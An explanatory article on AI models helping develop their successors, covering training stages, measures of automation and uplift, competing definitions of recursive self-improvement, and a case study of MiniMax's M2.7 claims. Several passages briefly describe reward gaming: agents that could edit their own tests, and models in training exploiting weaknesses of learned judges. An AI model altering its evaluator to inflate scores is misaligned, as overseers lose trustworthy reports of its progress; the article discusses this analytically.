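# AI systems that help build their successors: how their autonomy is defined and measured

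## What work goes into building an AI model?

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now use those models to help build the next ones. Models write training code, sift training data, grade other models' answers and run experiments. The far end of this trend is called recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Researchers disagree about how much human involvement the term allows. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a system that could design and develop its own successor unaided, and says that Anthropic has not yet reached that point.

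Several companies have quantified how much their models contribute to this work, and the numbers are large. Each number is a share or multiple of some quantity, which is hard to identify without knowing what the work consists of.

### From raw text to a released model

A language model consists mainly of weights, billions of numbers that determine what text it produces in response to other text. Training adjusts those numbers. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, goes through several kinds of training in a row.

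Teams first collect web pages, code, books and scientific papers, then remove duplicates and low-quality text. Traditional filters listed by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* are as simple as sentence counts and profanity checks. In pretraining, the model receives stretches of this text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights to make that token slightly more likely. After a huge number of these adjustments, the model has what *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls "broad but unspecific capabilities". Many developers then add a mid-training phase, which *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) credits with making the later stages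 work better. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of instructions paired with good responses.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scored attempts at tasks. The developer places the model in an environment, the setting in which it can act. For a programming task, this might be an isolated computer containing some code, a bug report and a set of tests. The model issues commands one at a time, receiving the result of each, until it finishes or runs out of steps. The attempt then earns a reward, a number that is high if, for example, the tests pass. An algorithm adjusts the weights to make the kind of behaviour that earned high rewards more likely, and the model tries again with the new weights. A training run is one complete process of this kind, from the starting weights to the final ones.

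Most of the time goes into the model's attempts, which engineers call rollouts. *PEARL* (2026) reports an experiment in which a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, practised fixing software bugs. Rollouts took 81.8% of the running time, even though they ran on four times as many GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic) as the weight updates.

Rewards are easy to compute when a task has an objective check. When it has none, developers usually use a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rank the answers. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers preferred objective checks and used a reward model for the remaining tasks. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a recipe that used a reward model for open-ended questions but left out prompts with complicated instructions, because the reward model could not reliably tell whether an answer had followed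 them.

A trained model only produces text by itself. To carry out tasks, it needs a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that supplies tools, memory and instructions, runs the commands the model writes and feeds back the results. A model that works this way over many steps is an agent. A better harness can make an agent much more useful without changing the model's weights, so the system can improve even when the model doesn't. Work done in a harness can also provide training data for the model. The Arcee team ran coding tasks in a harness called OpenCode, recorded every edit, tool call and test result, and trained the model on the recordings.

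Developers test the model throughout development. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on coding, mathematics, science and tool use, including 81.1 on SWE-bench Verified, where a model must fix real bugs, and 35.2 without tools on HLE, a set of very hard academic questions. Finally, the company decides whether and how to release the model. Many companies sell access and keep the weights private. By contrast, the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model whose developers published the weights from every major stage, along with the data mixtures, training code and evaluation procedures.

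### Engineering, research and the loop between them

Anthropic divides the work into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next.

The engineering half of the work is easy to underrate. Across twelve production jobs, the reinforcement learning system behind Beam processed more than 80 million rollouts, using up to 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for running the model. At that scale, something is always breaking. When an agent's computer crashes in the middle of a task, the edited files and installed packages are lost, and a restart has to restore them to a state that matches what the model has already seen. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recovery system for these crashes that restored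 failed environments 1.5 to 3.5 times faster. Long runs depend on this kind of engineering, even though it doesn't add to anyone's understanding of AI.

The two halves are hard to separate. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a server problem changed how the models were trained. The servers hosting the model's tools could not keep up during reinforcement learning, so the team dropped tool-use tasks from the run, and the released models learned to use tools from fine-tuning examples alone. According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on AI policy, executives at AI companies have said for years that the distinction is false, and most research there is laborious work for small gains, such as adjusting the architecture, cleaning a dataset or speeding up a tool. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that these gains together let a company get roughly four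 times as much out of the same computing power each year.

The distinction is still worth keeping, because models are much better at some steps of the research loop than at others. In this loop, someone proposes a change, implements it, runs it, evaluates the result, decides whether to keep it, and then starts again.

A small public program called autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, runs this loop on a single GPU. The task is to train a small language model as well as possible in a fixed amount of time. The measure is how many bits the model needs, on average, to encode each byte of text that it did not see in training; a model that predicts the text better needs fewer. One turn of the loop goes like this:

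1. The agent proposes a change, for instance a different learning rate (the size of each nudge to the weights).
2. It edits the training code accordingly.
3. It runs the training until the time is up.
4. A fixed test, which the agent may not alter, computes the score.
5. If the score improved, the change stays. Otherwise the agent discards it and tries something else.

*Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, a course page about the program, reports that one agent ran 126 experiments in this way and lowered the score from 0.998 to 0.970, an improvement of just under 3%. The tricks it found on the small model also worked on a model with twice as many layers, and they helped cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

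All five steps ran without a human decision, but Karpathy had chosen the goal, the time limit and the score, so the loop was fully closed only within those limits. Locking the test was important because an agent that could edit it might improve its score without improving the model. The set-up also depends on experiments needing little compute. A bad idea tested on one GPU wastes a little electricity, but an experiment at a frontier company can occupy a large cluster for days, and deciding what to run then becomes most of the problem.

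### Where a model can do the work

Models first entered this process by helping to prepare training data. To build a collection called FineWeb-Edu, its makers had a Llama model rate web pages for educational value and used the ratings to train a filter. A later method, Craw4LLM, uses a model earlier in the process, to choose which pages to download. Yang and colleagues report that it reached over 95% of the performance of an ideal selection after visiting 21% of the pages. Models also write training examples from scratch and, as reward models, grade other models' outputs.

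Writing code is the next stage where AI enters the work, and by far the one where it is used most. After that comes running experiments. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe how staff running experiments at scale spread jobs over many machines, watch for signs of failure and step in while the jobs are running. Anthropic gives an example of an agent doing some of this. After a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting after another until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic thinks it would normally take two or three days. The example is a single incident chosen by the company that sells the model, but it gives a fair idea of the work involved.

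Models have less of a track record at proposing experiments. Chan and colleagues cite an early study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. Picking the better of two ideas is easier than coming up with a good one. The task furthest from automation is setting direction, which means deciding which problems deserve a year of work and which results to trust. Anthropic says that large gaps remain between Claude and skilled people in choosing goals, in engineering as well as research. *On Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that setting direction is also hard to automate because someone has to divide scarce computing power among rival projects, which involves persuasion and office politics.

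What has changed over time is mostly the size of the job that a person hands to AI. By Anthropic's account, its staff wrote code and documents by hand until 2023, then began asking chatbots for short snippets and pasting them into their editors. From 2025, coding agents wrote and edited whole files. By mid-2026, agents were running the code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents. A person who uses a snippet still makes every decision around it, whereas an agent that works for an afternoon makes hundreds of small decisions that nobody reviews one by one.

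### Why more work is not the same as faster progress

AI research needs both labour and computing power. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers without computing power cannot find out which of their ideas work, and that chips are of little use until someone thinks of something worth running on them.

If an experiment takes one day to program and one day to run, an AI agent that programs instantly cuts the total from two days to one. The pace only doubles, even though AI does all of the programming. If the researcher already programmed each experiment while the previous one ran, so that the chips were never idle, instant programming would not increase the number of experiments. It could only free time for choosing better ones. This follows from Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit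 the pace of the whole. At Anthropic, for example, human review of all the new code has already become a bottleneck.

Companies need computing power for the final training run as well as for experiments. Models improve partly because researchers find better methods and partly because companies spend more on that run. Faster researchers do not directly increase that spending. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) therefore counts labour, computing power for experiments and computing power for training as separate inputs.

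The automation share, one of three measures to distinguish, is the fraction of some defined quantity of work that AI does. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026, measured in lines. The percentage would be different if the work were measured in hours, tasks or decisions.

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies what one researcher produces in a given time, compared with the same person working without it. Cotra describes an uplift of ten as each researcher getting ten days of work done in one calendar day. Hiring ten times as many researchers would not achieve that, because people in large teams get in each other's way. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked about gains in speed and value separately, because a person can quickly finish many tasks that have little value.

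The share of work that AI automates does not convert directly into an uplift. If AI writes 90% of the lines of code, the researcher is not ten times as productive, because someone still has to explain the task and check the result, and many of those lines would not have been written without AI. Estimating uplift from the amount of output also requires a model of the rest of the job. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimates that this corresponds to an uplift of about 2.5, and notes that some colleagues disagree.

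The progress speed-up is the factor by which AI multiplies the overall pace at which models improve. It is normally smaller than the uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, considers a company where everyone works four times as fast with the same computing power. Greenblatt guesses that research on methods would then go about 2.15 times as fast. Methods account for roughly two thirds of progress in this calculation and bigger training runs for the rest, so models would improve about 1.75 times as fast. The same formula gives 1.3 to 2.1 under the other weightings of labour against computing power that Greenblatt finds somewhat plausible.

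Another approach is to measure how fast models are improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does this using the company's internal data, and according to Cotra it found that progress had become about twice as fast. Such a measurement combines the effects of every cause, including any extra computing power the company bought. Only the part due to AI counts as a progress speed-up in the sense used here, and separating it out requires further evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted.

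## What counts as a model improving itself?

Even if AI writes 80% of a company's code, whether the company's models are improving themselves depends on the definition of self-improvement. The definitions in use differ even on ordinary cases, such as an agent rewriting its own instructions.

### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow and leave people far behind.

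Good's definition almost directly implies that such a machine could design better ones. The explosion requires a further assumption, because progress could slow to a crawl if each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Good's machine also surpasses people at everything before it designs anything. His definition therefore doesn't cover real models, which took over parts of AI development while they were still worse than people at other parts, such as choosing goals.

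Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ in how much they require. LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an entry on a forum about rationality and AI, reserves the term for improvements to a system's own ability to improve itself. An agent that gets better at improving itself makes larger and larger gains, while one that improves only in other ways makes steady progress. Whether the gains actually grow depends on how fast the remaining improvements get harder. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* uses the term for a system that improves its own architecture, training process or code and then uses the improved version to make further improvements. The loosest definition, from the software developer Willison (2026), is "when AI systems help train their successors". Models met that definition when they began filtering training data for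 later models.

### What improves, and who checks it

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 along two axes, the first of which is what the system improves. In 393 papers, it is the system's behaviour in use, as when a model redrafts an answer, adjusts its weights for a single query or builds up its harness. A better harness remains after the session ends, but a better draft does not. Another 340 papers cover the trained policy, meaning the behaviour stored in the weights, which a model can improve by generating data or rewards for its own training. In 318, the system improves the evaluator, which is whatever decides what counts as better, such as a set of tests or a reward model. In 139, it improves the research process by proposing hypotheses and running experiments about AI. The remaining 60 cover theory, limits and safety.

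The other axis is how closed the loop is, which Chen and colleagues define by who validates a change. With a human *in* the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human *on* the loop, an automatic signal determines which changes look good, while people audit the outcomes and control what is deployed. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its changes without human review. Nearly all the papers have a human on the loop.

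This is narrower than counting the steps that run without a human decision. Karpathy's autoresearch program ran all five of its steps unaided, but a person had written and locked the test. The survey's proportions describe what researchers publish, which may differ a good deal from what frontier companies do. The papers came from keyword searches, a single annotator classified them, and about one in seven of the 379 added in a second search were off-topic.

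Chen and colleagues use the two axes to distinguish bounded self-refinement from open-ended recursive self-improvement, which often go by the same name. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no external check on the changes. An agent that rewrites its code to pass more tests is engaged in bounded self-refinement. If it can also rewrite the tests, and no other check remains, the process is open-ended.

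The evaluator matters so much because an improvement loop keeps whatever scores higher. When the score and the real quality come apart, the loop carries on, but it now keeps the wrong changes. Chen and colleagues rank the available signals from most to least reliable:

1. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, never accept an invalid proof.
2. Execution feedback comes from running something: tests, compilers, benchmarks. It is reliable but incomplete, since wrong code can pass every test.
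3. Learned judges are reward models, or language models that grade other models' work. Their verdicts are only as good as their competence, and a model in training can learn to exploit their weaknesses.
4. Intrinsic signals come from the model itself, for example its confidence or the agreement among its answers. They are the cheapest and the easiest to game.

When a model judges its own work, it tends to repeat the mistakes it made in producing it. One study in the survey found that when rewards rise with the model's confidence, training reinforces the mistakes the model is surest of. Another, Mirror Loop, had models from three providers criticise their own output for ten rounds with no outside information. A measure of how much the output changed in each round fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they already had. The amount of change rose again after a single verification step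 in the third round.

From such results Chen and colleagues conclude that self-improvement is "only as real as its verification". They noticed a link between strong checks and strong improvement across the papers but did not measure it. Part of the link may reflect what researchers choose to study, because automatic checks make experiments quick to run and easy to publish. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports that 31 of 45 self-improving systems improved against a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. This could be because strong checks help systems improve or because researchers favor tasks that have them. A good check also doesn't guarantee improvement. In one experiment in the survey, a model's coding scores climbed during training and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though the reward came from an objective pass-or-fail check.

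Even a perfect checker doesn't test whether a question is worth asking. A proof checker, for example, can confirm a proof whether or not the theorem was worth proving. Chen and colleagues therefore divide setting research direction into two abilities. The first is judging a proposed direction, which is a kind of verification that researchers can test. SoundnessBench tests this ability with 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with the reviewers' soundness scores. Twelve frontier models rated the proposals too optimistically to be trusted as the only filter. The second ability is coming up with directions, or noticing that a question is no longer worth pursuing, and Chen and colleagues know of no benchmark for it.

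### Definitions by outcome

The survey classifies methods. Other definitions set a finish line and leave the method open.

For Anthropic, the end point is a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. The company's timeline labels this stage "closing the loop" and dates it "20XX?". A demonstration that Anthropic published in April 2026 did not meet this standard. Agents designed every experiment in a safety research project, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The definition sets no minimum speed, so a system that took ten years to build a slightly better successor without help would meet it.

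Ajeya Cotra's definition is based on the speed of progress. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra counts AI research and development as fully automated when the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. At exactly 25%, a year's progress would take sixteen months. Cotra calls the number "pretty arbitrary" and places it among three milestones. AI reaches adequacy when it can make any progress without people, parity when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people would, and supremacy when removing the people would speed progress up. The 25% threshold is somewhat beyond parity.

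The losses from removing people and from removing machines need not add up to 100%, because people and machines depend on each other. In Cotra's farming example, removing machinery would probably cut yields by well over 90%, but removing people would cut them by 100%, so farm machines have not reached even adequacy. Similarly, AI could write nearly all of a company's code and progress could still stop if the staff left. Cotra thought the agents that existed at the time of writing would probably get badly stuck without staff, halting progress within weeks.

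In practice, no company will run the test. Cotra points out that nobody would hand research over to AI that might be only just adequate, so outsiders will struggle to tell when AI reaches that point. A short trial could also overstate the AI's ability, since the agents could work for a while from plans the staff left behind.

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues at Amazon (2026) propose a standard that a team can test. They argue that any system that deserves to be called an autonomous researcher must eventually be able to post-train a frontier-class model from end to end. Post-training covers the stages after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They offer their own system as "one datapoint" of this standard being met. Its agents post-trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model over several weeks, with no human intervention between the initial set-up and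 the final submission.

The significance of that datapoint depends on what "end to end" and "frontier-class" mean. People supplied a pretrained model, a data pipeline, and working code for training and evaluation before the run started. One agent revised the search plan after each round, but it could not edit the rules that governed it. A 30-billion-parameter model is also small by frontier standards. Shi and colleagues have run the same system on models of 120 and 550 billion parameters, but they say this shows only that the loop runs at those sizes, because they had no human result to compare it with. The bar is also only a necessary condition, since a system could clear it and still be unable to design a new architecture or pretrain a model.

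Weco, a company that builds AI agents for machine-learning research, published a four-level scale of self-improvement in July 2026, which is quoted on *RSI Lab*, a demonstration site for improvement loops. At Level 0 (Delegation), a system runs the whole research loop on itself but improves more slowly than human researchers would improve it. At Level 1 (Net positive), it improves itself more efficiently than people do by hand. At Level 2 (Ignition), each version is also better at making improvements than its predecessor on the same budget, which makes the LessWrong definition testable. At Level 3 (Inflection), the gains grow with each generation while the effort stays fixed, which is close to Good's explosion.

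The ladder states its comparison more explicitly than the other definitions do. A Level 1 claim requires a fair human baseline, a fixed budget, improvement sustained over many steps, and gains on several benchmarks. Weco claims this level for its own system, AIDE². According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), the baseline was an agent that Weco's engineers had tuned by hand for two years. To test for Level 2, Weco gave one of the improved agents the job of improving agents. This agent converged faster than the original improver, but its final results were not significantly better. Weco evaluated its own system on its own ladder, though it reported that the system did not reach Level 2.

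### Five cases under five definitions

The differences are easier to see in examples. One model drafts an answer, criticises it and writes a better one. Another model solves thousands of maths problems, a script keeps the correct solutions, and engineers train the model on them. An agent rewrites the prompts and tools in its own harness and keeps the changes that raise its score on a fixed benchmark. People give another agent a goal and a budget, and the agent changes a training recipe, uses it to train a model and evaluates the result. Finally, an agent decides which problems the next year of research should address and how to divide the computing power among them.

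| Case | Survey's two axes | Successor built fully autonomously (Anthropic) | Under 25% slowdown without staff (Cotra) | End-to-end frontier post-training | Weco's ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model revises its answer | Bounded; behaviour in use | No | No | No | Below Level 0 |
| Model trains on data it generated | Bounded; trained policy | No | No | No, if people run the pipeline | Below Level 0, if people run the pipeline |
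| Agent edits its harness | Bounded while the benchmark is fixed; behaviour in use | No | No | No, the weights stay the same | Level 0 or higher, depending on the human baseline |
| Agent runs a training experiment | Bounded; research process | No, people set the goal | No, unless agents can also do the rest of the staff's work | Yes, if it covers the whole of post-training for a frontier-class model | Level 0 or higher if the result improves the agent; otherwise off the ladder |
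| Agent chooses the research programme | Research process; open-ended if the agent also sets the criteria for success | Only if it also builds the successor | Only if progress holds up without the staff | Not required | Not required |

Most of these verdicts come from applying each definition's wording to the case. However, Chen and colleagues classify the kinds of work in the first four rows themselves, and *RSI Lab* places answer revision with a fixed rubric below Weco's levels.

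Only the survey counts revising an answer as self-improvement, because its definition includes a system's outputs as well as the system itself. Schmid warns in *Recursive Self-Improvement* that retrying a failed task is easy to mistake for learning. Writing a second draft doesn't change the model, so it will start the next task no better than before.

The definitions disagree most about harness editing. An agent could reach Weco's Level 2 by rewriting only its own prompts, tools and search procedure, but those changes would not count as progress under the post-training bar. Both verdicts are reasonable, since the agent gets better while the model inside it stays the same. When a headline calls a system "self-improving", it is therefore worth checking whether any weights changed.

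Running experiments is also a different ability from choosing the research programme. Turing Post discusses a study by researchers from Tsinghua University and elsewhere of agents that post-train other models. The study separates an agent's ability to follow an existing training plan from a higher level of ability, and Turing Post summarises the difference as "Iteration Is Not the Same as Rethinking". A system that only ever works towards goals set by people could fully meet the post-training bar and reach the top of Weco's ladder, but it could not fully meet Anthropic's definition.

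At every documented step of Weco's ladder, people keep something fixed. *RSI Lab* describes this as a frozen layer that moves up as the system gains autonomy. In AIDE², the agent's code and the software that evaluated it could change, but the hidden test scores and the dollar budget could not. In *AI Engineer World's Fair 2026*, Weco's chief executive, Jiang (2026), similarly says that engineers have moved "up the stack, not out of it" and now design the evaluations that agents work towards.

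The Amazon system is a borderline case, but its process was bounded on the survey's definition. During its run, it detected that its internal score no longer tracked the public leaderboard, and it stopped optimizing for that score. This changed part of its own evaluator, as an open-ended process might, but its fixed rules made the leaderboard authoritative, and it could not alter the leaderboard.

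Anthropic's and Cotra's definitions look similar, but either can be met without the other. A system that needed ten years to build its successor unaided would meet Anthropic's definition but fall far short of Cotra's. Conversely, AI might do all the technical work while a company's executives kept choosing the goals. If firing the technical staff slowed progress by only 20%, Cotra would count the research as fully automated, but Anthropic's definition wouldn't be met because no system would be designing its successor fully autonomously.

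### Whether "self" is the right word

In most of the published experiments, one model improves a different one. In AIDE², for example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 proposed rewrites to an agent that ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, according to Noqta. The rewrites improved only the harness around Gemini, and neither model's weights changed. AIDE² improved itself only if "itself" refers to the whole system, including both models and all the code.

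*Harness Self-Evolution*, a reference page on agents, summarises research in which some models were better at updating a harness and others were better at benefiting from the updates. It suggests that using different models for the two roles may work best.

Training experiments are harder to describe as self-improvement. The Amazon agents trained a Nemotron model that never took over their work. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), an autonomous system post-trained four models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. On code generation, the smallest came close to the 68.9% scored by its developer's instruction-tuned version. This is useful evidence of what agents can do in a training experiment, but models this small are unlikely to replace the agent that trained them. If the trained model plays no part in the next round, the agent has not improved itself, however little help it needed.

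A stricter test would be whether the improved system does the next round of improving, as the Institute for Security and Technology's definition requires. By this test, "self" can refer to a line of models rather than a single model. If one version of Claude helps build the next, which then takes over the work, the line has improved itself even though no model has changed its own weights. Good's argument requires only this kind of self-improvement, because its machines design other machines. Chen and colleagues make a related point about automated research, where improvement "compounds across systems, not within one".

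"Self" can also mean "without people". *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) rejects self-improvement in this sense as a goal, because it aims to remove people from the loop as quickly as possible. The paper instead recommends "co-improvement", in which developers build AI to do research together with people, and argues that this speeds up the research and lets people steer it. If a company followed this advice, each model could contribute more to its successor than the previous model did, and progress could accelerate as a result. This would never count as recursive self-improvement under Anthropic's definition, because people would still be taking part.

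## What did MiniMax's M2.7 do in its own development?

MiniMax, an AI company in Shanghai, released the language model M2.7 on 18 March 2026. In the launch post, MiniMax (2026) called it "our first model deeply participating in its own evolution". MiniMax has since released stronger models, up to M4 in December, but M2.7 remains a useful case because the company described the model's role in its own development in both the launch post and a technical report from May, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

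MiniMax reported that M2.7 handled 30 to 50% of a research team's workflow, raised a test score by 30% by editing a harness, and won medals in about two thirds of its attempts at a set of machine-learning competitions. Only the workflow figure measures how much of the model-development work M2.7 did.

### The research team's workflow

In MiniMax's Model Iteration System, researchers on the reinforcement learning team set goals, guide an agent by chat and review its output. The agent works in a harness with persistent memory, reusable skills, safety guardrails and tools for running evaluations. An internal version of M2.7 built this harness, and according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, people wrote none of its code.

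The two documents together give this division of labour:

| Stage | Agent | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Before a run | Reviews the literature, tracks the experiment's specification, moves data into place, launches the run | Propose the idea, set the goals, lead the planning |
| During a run | Monitors progress, reads logs, diagnoses odd metrics, fixes code, submits the fixes, runs quick tests, adjusts settings | Discuss problems and make the critical decisions |
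| Review | Continues limited analysis between reviews | Check the results and decide on major changes |

The workflow has two loops. In one, the agent keeps analysing and fixing things without waiting for a person. In the other, a person reviews the results and decides where the research goes next. The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* describes MiniMax's diagram as having five stages, from planning to the next iteration. Some are autonomous, and in others people and the agent work together. Computing the agent's share requires deciding how much of each joint stage to credit to the agent, and MiniMax doesn't explain how it did this.

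MiniMax also words the figure differently in two places. It wrote in the launch post that M2.7 is "capable of handling 30%-50% of the workflow", and later wrote in the technical report that the model is "absorbing 30% to 50% of the daily iteration workload". The first wording describes what the model can do, and the second describes what it does every day. "Workflow" also sounds like a count of steps, while "workload" sounds more like hours. MiniMax doesn't define either term or explain whether the range reflects differences between experiments, differences between days or its own uncertainty.

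Press reports differed on what work the figure covered. CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026) cites a company statement that limited it to "certain research and development scenarios". VentureBeat wrote that M2.7 handled this share of "its own development workflow", which would include pretraining, data collection and all other work on the model. MiniMax's own account supports only the narrower version, since its example is the daily routine of one team. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* treats the number as an internal estimate that outsiders have too little detail to reproduce. MiniMax's download page for M2.7's weights repeats the harness and competition results but omits the figure.

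In February 2026, MiniMax reported that M2.5, the model before M2.7, completed 30% of all tasks at the company, including those in sales, HR and finance, and wrote 80% of newly committed code. Either figure could be cited as the share of MiniMax's work done by AI, so the answer depends heavily on which quantity is measured.

### A hundred rounds of editing a harness

In a separate experiment, MiniMax asked M2.7 to improve a model's programming performance in one of the company's internal harnesses. In each round, M2.7 studied failed attempts, planned a change, edited the harness's code, ran the evaluations, compared the scores, and kept or reverted the change. It completed more than 100 rounds without human involvement. Karpathy's autoresearch uses the same kind of loop, but its agent edits training code instead of a harness.

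MiniMax describes three kinds of improvement that M2.7 found:

- **Sampling settings.** A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then picks one. The temperature setting controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. Frequency and presence penalties make it less likely to pick tokens that have already appeared. M2.7 searched for the best combination of these settings.
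- **Workflow rules.** These are more specific instructions for the model. One of them tells it to search other files for the same bug pattern after fixing a bug.
- **Loop detection.** M2.7 added code to catch an agent that has got stuck repeating itself.

None of these changes alters the model's weights, so given the same input, it would compute the same probabilities after the hundredth round as before the first. The sampling settings apply after the model has computed its probabilities, the rules are part of its input, and loop detection is ordinary software. Anyone running the model in a different harness would have to copy the changes to get the benefit. The gains could be incorporated into the weights only if MiniMax later trained a model on work done in the improved harness.

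MiniMax reports a 30% improvement on internal evaluation sets, but it gives no starting or final score, so the gain could be relative or absolute. If the starting score were 50%, a 30% relative gain would raise it to 65%, and a 30-point absolute gain would raise it to 80%.

MiniMax also doesn't state whether it measured the gain on held-out tasks, meaning tasks that played no part in choosing which changes to keep. If it didn't, selecting changes over 100 rounds could have inflated the gain considerably through luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 test tasks, whichever of 100 harness versions it uses. By luck alone, it would typically solve about 62 tasks with the best-scoring version, which would look like a relative gain of nearly a quarter. Larger test sets and repeated runs would shrink this effect, but MiniMax doesn't describe either. The gain is unlikely to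 be pure luck, because changes such as loop detection should help on many tasks, but its true size is unknown.

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improvement research, covers two newer benchmarks that address this problem directly. In HarnessDev, an agent refines a harness on one set of tasks, and the benchmark measures the gain on another. EvoAgentBench tests evolved agents on unseen tasks and compares them with a control that has not evolved.

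MiniMax also doesn't specify whether AI or people wrote the tests behind the 30% gain. The company says its internal harness builds evaluation sets for the company's tasks and uses them to revise itself. If the gain came from sets like these, AI produced both the changes and part of the standard for judging them. A fixed test set written by people would make the process bounded self-refinement, as Chen and colleagues define it.

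MiniMax also gives no human baseline, such as the hand-tuned agent in Weco's test, and doesn't report how much its harness had already been tuned. A 30% gain would be impressive if the harness had been carefully tuned, but an engineer might improve a rough first version by that much in an afternoon.

### Twenty-two machine-learning competitions

MiniMax also tested M2.7 on MLE Bench Lite, OpenAI's set of 22 machine-learning competitions. M2.7 had 24 hours and a single GPU for each competition, and MiniMax ran the whole set three times. After each round of work, the agent wrote a memory file and criticised its own results, and later rounds built on these notes.

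The best run won nine gold medals, five silver and one bronze, or 15 out of a possible 22. The three runs had an average medal rate of 66.6%, or about 44 medals in 66 attempts, so their results were probably very similar. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same average. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 71.2%, which is only about three more medals than M2.7 over 66 attempts. In the launch post, MiniMax ranked M2.7 behind only GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but *The MiniMax-M2 Series* also lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 ahead, at 72.7%.

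The scoring here was sounder than in the harness experiment, or at least better described. MiniMax selected each competition entry by its score on validation data and awarded medals on separate test data. M2.5 scored 51.5%, about 15 points below M2.7. MiniMax says it used the same harness for every model on its agent benchmarks, so most of the improvement should come from the model itself.

MiniMax calls this result the most direct evidence of M2.7's capacity for self-evolution. It is good evidence that M2.7 can do small machine-learning projects unaided, which is useful for developing models. However, the models M2.7 trained were competition entries, and the work did not change its own weights or those of a successor. M2.7's medal rate rose over the 24 hours, but MiniMax reports no comparison run without the memory files and self-criticism, so part of the rise may come from having more attempts.

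The two documents also describe the harness for this test differently. In the post, MiniMax says "we designed and implemented" it, while the technical report says it contains no human-written code. Both could be true if staff designed the harness and M2.7 wrote the code, but MiniMax doesn't explain the difference.

None of the three results shows how much M2.7 improved by taking part in its own development. MiniMax claims that the gains from M2 to M2.7 on agent benchmarks already reflect self-evolution, but in the same report it links the size of those gains to its training data. It reports the steepest improvements in areas where it had added new types of task, including autonomous machine-learning engineering. Separating the two causes would require comparing M2.7 with a version developed without the agent's help, and MiniMax reports no such comparison.

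MiniMax's next model, M3, came closer to developing other models. In June 2026, MiniMax gave it four pretrained models and 12 hours to train them without human intervention. M3 scored 0.37 on this benchmark, compared with 0.42 for Claude Opus 4.7. This work did change weights, though not M3's own. MiniMax did not update the 30 to 50% figure in its M3 announcement.

### How one workflow can give several percentages

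An invented example shows why the missing definition matters. Suppose that one cycle of an experiment has ten steps and takes a researcher 20 hours. An agent then takes over five of the steps:

| Step | Hours without AI | Who does it now |
|---|---:|---|
| Choose the question | 3 | Researcher |
| Review the literature | 2 | Agent |
| Design the experiment | 4 | Researcher |
| Prepare the data | 1 | Agent |
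| Launch the run | 1 | Agent |
| Monitor the run | 1 | Agent |
| Fix bugs | 1 | Agent |
| Decide whether to change or stop the run | 1 | Researcher |
| Interpret the results | 4 | Researcher |
| Decide what to do next | 2 | Researcher |

The agent now does 50% of the steps, which used to take 6 of the 20 hours (30%), and makes none of the research decisions. The same division of labour therefore gives both ends of MiniMax's range, 30% if measured by time and 50% if measured by steps. There is no evidence that MiniMax arrived at its range this way, but nothing it has published rules this out.

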